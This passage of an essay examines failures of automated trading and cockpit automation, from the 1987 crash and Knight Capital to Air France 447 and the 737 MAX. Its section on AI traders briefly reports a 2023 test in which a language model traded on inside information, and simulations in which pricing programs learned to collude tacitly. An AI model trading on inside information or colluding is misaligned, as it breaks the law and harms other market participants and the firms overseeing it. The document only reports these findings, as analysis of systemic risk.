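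Supporters of trading programs argue that they prevent both error and dishonesty. A program, they say, feels no fear or greed, so it will not sell in a panic or double a losing bet. It does not mistype orders, and it has no career to protect by hiding its losses. Two traders made this kind of concealment famous. Nick Leeson, who traded in Singapore for the British bank Barings, hid losses of more than £800 million in an account meant for correcting errors, and the bank collapsed in 1995. Jérôme Kerviel, at the French bank Société Générale, disguised enormous unauthorised bets with fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. Closing the bets in January 2008 cost the bank €4.9 billion.

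Leeson also ran the office that settled his trades, so nobody independent was checking them. Giving the two jobs to different people would have helped, for the same reason that the two-person rule helps with nuclear weapons, and a bank can do that without automating anything.

### Cheaper trading

Computer trading has benefited investors. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* argues that electronic dealers displaced most traditional ones by lowering investors' costs, and warns that badly designed regulation could reverse these gains. A dealer earns the spread, the gap between the price at which it buys and the price at which it sells, so a narrower spread makes trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing its prices automatically, starting earlier for some shares than for others, which made trading by program easier. The economists Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used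 the staggered start to separate the effect of the programs from general trends, and found that spreads narrowed, mainly for large companies.

A narrow spread on an ordinary day is evidence of low trading costs and good liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much). It is weak evidence about conditions on the worst days, when the failures in this section happened.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

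Portfolio insurance was an early attempt to replace a frightened investor's judgement with a formula. Pension funds and other large investors used it to limit their losses on shares. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in cash at each level of the market, and the fund sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. According to the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), a typical model required selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall.

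Suppose a fund holds $100 million in shares and prices fall by 10 per cent. It sells a fifth of the remaining $90 million, which leaves $72 million in shares and $18 million in cash. If prices fall by another 10 per cent, the fund loses $7.2 million instead of $9 million. The strategy works because somebody else buys the $18 million of shares at close to the market price.

Finding a buyer is harder when many funds sell at once. Suppose insured funds hold $60 billion in shares and sell $12 billion of them after prices fall 10 per cent. If each $12 billion of sales lowers prices by another 5 per cent, the funds then have to sell roughly $6 billion more. If we ignore the shrinking value of their holdings, the falls of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on add up to 20 per cent, twice the original fall. If $12 billion of sales lowered prices by 10 per cent instead, each round would be as large as the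 first, and the fall would stop only when other investors chose to buy.

The effect on prices is invented, but the $60 billion is the lower end of the Task Force's estimate for October 1987. Bad trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers started that month's fall. By the evening of Friday 16 October the market had dropped about 10 per cent. Under their formulas, the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that the insurers had more to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply.

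On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell 22.6 per cent. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Other firms bought these cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares worth almost $100 million each before it stopped at about 2 p.m.

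Fear played no part in the formulas, but they produced the same orders as a panicking investor, who sells more as the price falls and takes whatever price is on offer. The funds had relied on what the Task Force called an "illusion of liquidity". In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the Task Force's staff says the problem was that the inventors of portfolio insurance and their imitators had sold it to too many investors.

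Others doubted that the programs had caused so much of the crash. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988) attributed it to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Culp, an analyst at a free-market institute in Washington, opposed the Brady recommendations and drew on an inquiry that the economist Merton Miller had led for the Chicago futures exchange. Grundfest (1988), in *October 19*, a bibliography of the many studies, noted that their analyses conflicted.

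The Brady report's own figures partly support the doubters. The insurers' $6 billion was about 15 per cent of the shares and futures traded that Monday. London shares had fallen 10 per cent by midday, before New York opened. People also sold with little regard to price. One mutual fund group, whose customers were asking for their money back, accounted for about a quarter of the first half-hour's trading in New York. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash faster and deeper, but nobody has shown how much of the 22.6 per cent fall it caused.

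### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

By 2010, programs were sending orders directly to the exchanges. The fastest programs belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long.

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about European debt had pushed American shares down. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the consequences in a joint report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces in edited form.

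The group's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The group had once made a sale at least this large partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon started selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund group's program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target was 900. If high-frequency traders raised the volume to 30,000 by trading with one another, the target rose to 2,700, although no new buyer had appeared.

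The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes, then another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund group's program kept selling until about 2.51 p.m.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically at the same moment, leaving staff to decide whether it was safe to go on. The staff could not tell whether the prices reflected a data error or a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and a significant number withdrew. Some sell orders then met only the token bids that dealers posted to satisfy exchange rules, and shares sold for a penny. Other shares sold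 for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Each firm's pause was a reasonable precaution, and a market can easily do without one dealer. But the same fall in prices triggered all the pauses, so the dealers stopped trading at the same time, much as backup components fail together in a common-cause failure.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging, that they made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and that its safeguards had worked as designed. That percentage understates the sale's relative size, because so much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Among investors who meant to hold their positions, sales exceeded purchases by about 30,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. The fund group's program sold 35,000 in that time. If everyone else had acted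 the same way without those sales, there would have been no shortage of buyers.

In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues classed only 16 of the 15,422 traders in the contract that day as high-frequency traders. They concluded that these 16 made the crash worse by how they responded to the selling, but did not start it. This fits the regulators' account.

In 2015 American prosecutors named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to post large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a trick called spoofing, which leads other traders to expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. The authorities said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May, but the orders cannot explain the crash by themselves, because he used the same method on many days when no crash followed.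 Although the program had no greed, it made it easier for a dishonest trader to mislead others, including other people's programs.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million because of software that nobody meant to run. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

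Knight's routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 the firm moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

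When the market opened on 1 August, the setting made the eighth server run Power Peg. Because it had no working counter, it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once the trades began, staff had to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

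The unwanted shares piled up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits. They could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from because the account held trades from several sources. Leeson had used an error account to hide his losses. Knight's staff reacted too slowly even though nobody there was hiding anything.

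Automation made the designers' errors at Knight far more expensive. A clerk who misread an instruction could not have made 4 million trades in one morning. People made every one of these errors, so the case could also count as further evidence that people are unreliable. The SEC thought a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the loss.

Knight also had an earlier warning, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD had made much the same mistake in 1979, when exercise data reached the live warning screens. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

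### Citigroup's mistyped basket, 2 May 2022

Trading programs still carry out orders that people have mistyped. On a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's British subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how such an order got through. The trader checked the total, but a price feed had failed and the software used a default price of minus one, so the total appeared as minus 58 million, which looked right. A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked past them. A warning that the software could not calculate the total value was at the bottom of the list.

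Fixed limits blocked more than half of the order. The rest, worth $189 billion according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and $196 billion according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, went to a program that divides large orders into small ones and sells them over the day. The program's controls suspended orders worth $163 billion, and it began selling the remainder. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time someone cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after it was entered. Fortune (2024) reports that the sale cost Citigroup $48 million and set off a brief fall of more than 4 per cent in major European indices.

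The trader cancelled the order, though two teams were also supposed to be watching. On one team, an employee covering for an absent desk did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader noticed the mistake on a separate screen for the desk's overall risk, which showed a large and growing bet in the wrong direction. NORAD's officers had caught their false alarms in the same way, by checking a source that did not share the fault.

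Automatic controls still stopped more than $400 billion of the $444 billion order. But a human broker who was told to sell that much in European shares would probably have telephoned to ask whether the client meant it.

### Halts, limits and kill switches

The Brady report recommended circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large price move. American exchanges introduced them for the whole market, but the fall in May 2010 was not large enough to trigger them. The SEC then approved five-minute halts for individual shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, starting with the largest companies. In November 2010 it also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that stop mistaken or excessively large orders before they reach the market. Some firms also have kill switches, which cut off a program that exceeds its limits.

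The five-second halt of 2010 is encouraging evidence for circuit breakers, though the price might have recovered without it. In an older example, the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading for about 45 minutes on 20 October 1987. The Dow Jones rose 125 points during the pause and lost almost 100 in the half-hour after futures trading resumed.

A halt can also encourage selling, because investors who expect one have a reason to sell first. In January 2016 China's exchanges introduced a rule that closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It was triggered on two of the first four trading days, and the regulators withdrew it. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, American market-wide halts paused trading for 15 minutes on four days. They worked more smoothly than China's, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

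Limits on orders work where firms have set them sensibly and connected them. The SEC's rule was already in force when Knight failed. According to the SEC (2013), Knight's was the first case it brought under the rule, and the firm paid $12 million. Both Knight and Citigroup had the missing safeguard in another part of the business. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, and Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of a basket for about nine years.

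Limits also go out of date. In March 2020, when prices were swinging wildly, Citigroup staff raised the threshold for suspending orders from a 5 per cent price move to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the 2022 error.

A safeguard can also cause an accident. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted orders for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended, but they did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The one-sided purchase drove up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

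### AI traders

The programs in these cases followed rules that people had written. Newer ones learn by trial and error, or use large language models to read the news and decide what to trade. They could fail without a dishonest employee or the kind of error designers made in the older programs. In a 2023 test, for example, a language model traded on inside information.

One concern is collusion, in which competitors keep prices favourable to themselves. The law on collusion mostly requires evidence of an agreement, but programs may be able to collude without one. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two competing firms whose programs set prices and could see only market prices and their own profits. The programs could reach high, collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36 per cent of the simulations, both programs had learned to respond so harshly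 to a price cut that cutting prices for one round was unprofitable. Completing 50,000 rounds would take 137 years at one price change a day, or 14 hours at one a second.

Frick's programs set prices for goods, but the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji reported a similar result for simulated securities trading in 2025, again without communication between the programs. The evidence is thinner outside simulations. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds no consensus on whether algorithmic collusion exists, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of trading by language models, treats unspoken collusion and flash crashes among such agents as plausible risks.

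A second concern is that similar models will make the same trades, as the portfolio insurers did. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and compared their trades after removing the part that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. What remained was more similar among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them.

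If such deviations were independent, they would largely cancel out in a big market. When they are correlated, the variance of the average is:

*variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²*

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's deviations, ρ is the average correlation between two traders, and N is the number of traders. The second term does not shrink as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated this term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to about 0.002, but ten of these models would reduce it only to about 0.011. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for trust, with models in place of guards.

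Acting alike can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market where a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. The test was harsh, because the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure. The first result does not show that the models would price shares better than people do, because random traders are a low standard.

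The value of a better model may also depend on how few competitors have it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies a game in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In a game with 100 players, 75 might use a weaker model and lean towards side A, splitting 45 to 30. The other 25 use a stronger model that detects this lean, and 20 of them choose B. Each side now has 50 players. If any more players switch to the stronger model, B becomes the crowded side and the stronger model's users start to lose.

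In a pilot with 11 players, a single copy of the stronger model had a small, uncertain advantage. Two or three copies had none, and six did worse than the weaker model. Giving each player a private random number to help it differ from the others did not restore the advantage, and few of the choices in the logs followed the number. The pilot used one pair of models, so the exact number of copies at which the advantage disappears may differ for other models.

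*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. It also examined published designs for AI traders and found that none included the controls it tested, which market rules require. A firm that deployed one of these designs unchanged would repeat Knight's mistake.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and amplify a shock, and that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Experiments at the Federal Reserve were more reassuring. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that language models in those experiments followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. But the survey also describes an experiment in which models copied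 analysts' ratings in their instructions. Both results can be right, since models that ignore one another will still trade alike if they all read the same analyst. Nobody has yet recorded how AI traders at different firms act together in a live market, and supervisors would need such records to detect herding.

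## Airliner crashes and the plan for fewer pilots, 2009 to 2026

Airliners have become much safer since their makers defended the new cockpits in the 1990s, and the accident record is still the best evidence for automation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their equipment. Each rate is a ten-year average:

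| Generation | Main new equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Screens, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

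The drop from 2.45 to 0.04 exaggerates the effect of automation because it compares the 1970s with the 2020s. Engines, air traffic control and pilot training improved in between, and Airbus also credits regulation and safety culture. The third and fourth generations are easier to compare because both rates cover 2016 to 2025. The fourth generation had about a third as many fatal accidents per flight, though its aircraft may also have been younger and had richer owners.

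The types of accident also suggest that envelope protection made flying safer. It should mainly prevent loss of control, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. The rate of accidents in which the aircraft ran off the runway was only 60 per cent lower. Both figures compare averages over each generation's whole service life, however, so the third generation's averages include the 1980s.

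Airbus's counting rules affect these rates, and Airbus built the aircraft that made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It excludes suicide and sabotage, counts the Boeing 737 MAX as third generation, and leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025 until investigators classify it. Fourth-generation aircraft made very roughly 150 million flights in those ten years, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights means about six fatal accidents. Adding the two MAX crashes and the Air India crash would make nine, or 0.06 per million, which is still about half the third generation's rate.

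### Taking over at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System provides more direct evidence that a machine can correct a pilot's failure. It compares a fighter's path with a map of the terrain. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, it steers the aircraft away from the ground and then hands back control. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

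The Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a case in which an F-16 pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. The laboratory helped to develop the system, so it has an interest in a high count, but an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have crashed without it.

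This reverses the usual handover, because the machine takes control from a pilot who has stopped coping. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on how well a surprised pilot performs. The pilot flies the rest of the time and so stays in practice.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection.

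The BEA, the French accident investigation office, found in its 2012 final report that the correct airspeed was available again within about a minute. By then the co-pilot who was flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, lost speed and stalled. He kept pulling for most of the fall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots realized that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

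A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning's design then made the situation more confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the stall had worsened. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

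The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Bainbridge had described this gap in 1983, and the co-pilots faced it at night, in turbulence, with several alarms going off.

Most crews coped with the same failure. In an interim report, the BEA examined 13 other cases of lost or false airspeed readings. Those aircraft generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents. One fatal failure in 14 handovers would be far too high a rate if such handovers were common, but the sample is small and crews may not have reported every harmless case.

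The crash led to changes in training and equipment. American regulators required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator. Newer aircraft such as the Boeing 787 can estimate their airspeed from other sensors. This added automation was a reasonable remedy for the automation failure because it makes this kind of handover rarer.

### Germanwings 9525, 2015

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have reinforced cockpit doors. Crew outside can enter an emergency code if the pilots stop responding, but anyone inside can keep the door locked, in case a hijacker has forced a crew member to reveal the code.

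On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and lowered the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He did not answer air traffic controllers or the captain, who called, knocked and tried to break the door down. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

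The BEA concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot had acted deliberately. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but nobody told the airline or the aviation authorities. The BEA thought that fear of losing his licence and income had probably discouraged the co-pilot from reporting his illness, and that German doctors lacked clear rules on when they could break confidentiality. The American program for screening nuclear crews had the same weakness, because it also relied on people to report problems.

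The autopilot worked, and the ground-proximity alarm sounded before the impact, but an alarm could not stop someone who was crashing the aircraft deliberately. Accident statistics that exclude suicide leave out this kind of danger, so they cannot support a claim that automation has reduced it.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, responded within days by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot stepped out, a flight attendant would take the empty seat. This resembled the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, except that the attendant could not fly the aircraft. In 2016 EASA let airlines decide whether to continue the practice, and German airlines dropped it the following year. They argued that it had not made flying safer and had added risks, such as opening the cockpit door more often.

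The crash of Air India 171, a Boeing 787, killed 260 people. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported in July 2025 that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position within about a second of each other, just after take-off from Ahmedabad. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The preliminary report did not establish how the switches moved, and in February 2026 Airbus still listed the cause of the crash as under investigation.

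### Control from the ground

After the Germanwings crash, some people proposed taking control of the aircraft away from a dangerous pilot. Klaus Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control company, suggested in April 2015 that staff on the ground might one day take over in an emergency. In 2006, Boeing had already patented an autopilot, intended for hijackings, that nobody on board could switch off once it was active.

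Pilots' unions raised the main objection, which is that a radio link able to take control of an aircraft from its pilots would also be valuable to attackers. The same month, the GAO warned that internet connections on airliners could give outsiders a route to the flight computers. A murderous pilot can destroy one aircraft at a time, but an intruder or a corrupt employee who broke into a shared control system might reach many of the more than 30,000 airliners that Airbus says are in service.

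If ground control prevented one deliberate crash every five years, it would prevent 20 in a century. If attackers broke into the system once in that century and brought down 30 aircraft, they would kill more people than it had saved. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which is a good reason not to build a ground-control link into every airliner.

An automatic takeover system on board would not need a radio link. Garmin, an American electronics company, sells a system for small aircraft that chooses an airport and lands the plane if the pilot collapses. The pilot can cancel it, so it does not protect people from a hostile pilot. A system that did would have to ignore the pilot's commands, and if it acted on false information, nobody on board could correct it.

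### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS, which turned the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The pilots' manual did not explain the system.

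On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report of 2019, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time with a switch on the control wheel. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

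A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, but their written report left out important details, so the mechanics did not find the real problem. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. It still let the MAX keep flying, relying on a bulletin that told pilots how to respond.

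On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after it left Addis Ababa. The crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as the bulletin advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating a failed sensor. On the two aircraft that crashed, the sensor failure set off several other alarms at once, so their crews had a harder task than the test pilots.

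The designers had therefore made two errors, and each made the other more dangerous. They used only one sensor, so a single broken part could trigger the system. They also overestimated the pilots, which made the single sensor seem acceptable because the safety analysis counted on the pilots as the backup. Makers of automatic equipment often call pilots unreliable, but Boeing's design depended on pilots responding correctly to a situation they had never been told about.

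Investigators disagreed about how far the crew contributed to the second crash. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of 2022. The American and French investigators accepted that MCAS had pushed the aircraft down, but argued that the report gave too little detail about the crew's handling of the aircraft, particularly its excessive speed. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, as it had saved the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash. But the crew had to overcome an emergency that would not have happened on a working aircraft without MCAS.

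Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. The FAA let it return in November 2020 with revised software that compared both angle-of-attack sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. The software could act only once each time the angle became too steep, and a pilot could always counter it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training.

### One pilot in the cruise

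European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. On long flights an airline may carry three or four so that they can take turns to rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. A possible later step would be to fly the whole trip with one pilot.

AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* summarises the case Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault made for having one pilot at the controls during cruise. This would ease a pilot shortage, let some long flights go with two pilots instead of three or four, and allow the resting pilot to sleep in a proper rest area rather than nap in the cockpit. The lone pilot would have to meet higher standards of experience and health. According to AviTrader, EASA official Boiardi considered the Airbus A350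 and possibly the Boeing 787 and 777X suitable because they exceed the minimum safety standards.

Fatigue is a serious problem with two pilots as well. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77 per cent of those surveyed had had microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, commissioned the analysis. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) reports 7,198 responses and notes that the poll was voluntary, so tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. Even a much lower figure would support the makers' point that pilots need better rest, but it would also mean that a pilot flying alone might fall asleep with nobody there to notice.

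EASA commissioned a study of whether solo cruising could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", for several reasons:

- **Incapacity.** In an older study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available instrument detects as wide a range of problems as a second pilot does.
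- **Sleepiness after waking.** A pilot's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure kept the woken pilot out of all decisions for the first 15 minutes, but most participants in one of the simulator experiments found this hard to follow.
- **Mistakes.** No known technology replaces a colleague's check of every decision. One lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.
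- **Toilet breaks.** The tested periods of solo flight lasted 150 minutes, while healthy people go a little over two hours between visits on average.

An emergency may not leave time for the second pilot to wake up fully. Air France 447 hit the sea less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

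Some results were more favourable. Crews in an A320 simulator handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period in which one pilot flew alone while the other slept. But the sleeping pilot had already woken and reached the cockpit before the fire began, and the experiment had few participants. 80 per cent of crews also reported high fatigue during the solo period.

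Rutten and colleagues could not properly assess the manufacturers' planned equipment because the companies had disclosed few details. They therefore concluded that nobody has demonstrated equal safety, which is a weaker claim than that solo cruising is more dangerous. They also expected no savings unless regulators let two pilots work longer flights. That assumption excludes the main financial benefit the manufacturers offered, which was the money airlines would save by flying without a third or fourth pilot.

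EASA accepted the conclusion and now wants "Smart Cockpit" technology proven first in aircraft with two pilots. Such a cockpit would monitor the pilots' alertness, reduce their workload and guard against security threats. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Testing with two pilots first is sensible because a second pilot would be present if the new equipment failed, but it can't fully test what happens when that pilot is asleep.

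The regulator is still pursuing automation that needs fewer people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes the agency's work on rules for AI, including rules for operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Unions want a permanent commitment to two pilots. *RCO Update* (2025), from ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined ALPA's campaign. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and give the flight a backup if one collapses. Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, calls the proposal "cost-cutting dressed up as progress".

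The unions want to protect jobs as well as safety, and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the EASA study supports each of Ambrosi's points. It does not show that two pilots will always be necessary. Nelson's statement that "one pilot means no backup" overstates the problem, because the second pilot would still be on board. However, that pilot might take too long to become useful or be locked out of the cockpit, as happened on the Germanwings flight.

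### The end of an American exemption

Pilots have some experience of flying small jets alone. From 1984, the FAA issued exemptions that let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone, although it had certified those models for two pilots. It ended the policy in September 2026. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three main reasons.

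First, a review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, improper training and falsified pilot checks. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. Second, the providers held the exemptions but did not stay in contact with the pilots, who might not know when an exemption had ended. Third, over 18 years, these Citations had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot.

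The notice also cites two fatal crashes in 2025. A crash in May killed six people on board. The FAA had found that the pilot received an improper check six months earlier. In the other crash, at Statesville, North Carolina, in December, the aircraft needed two pilots but had no qualified second pilot. Neither investigation had determined a probable cause when the FAA published the notice.

*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the National Business Aviation Association objected that the decision took effect on publication, without direct notice to the people affected. Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' group, questioned the evidence and filed freedom of information requests for the accident data.

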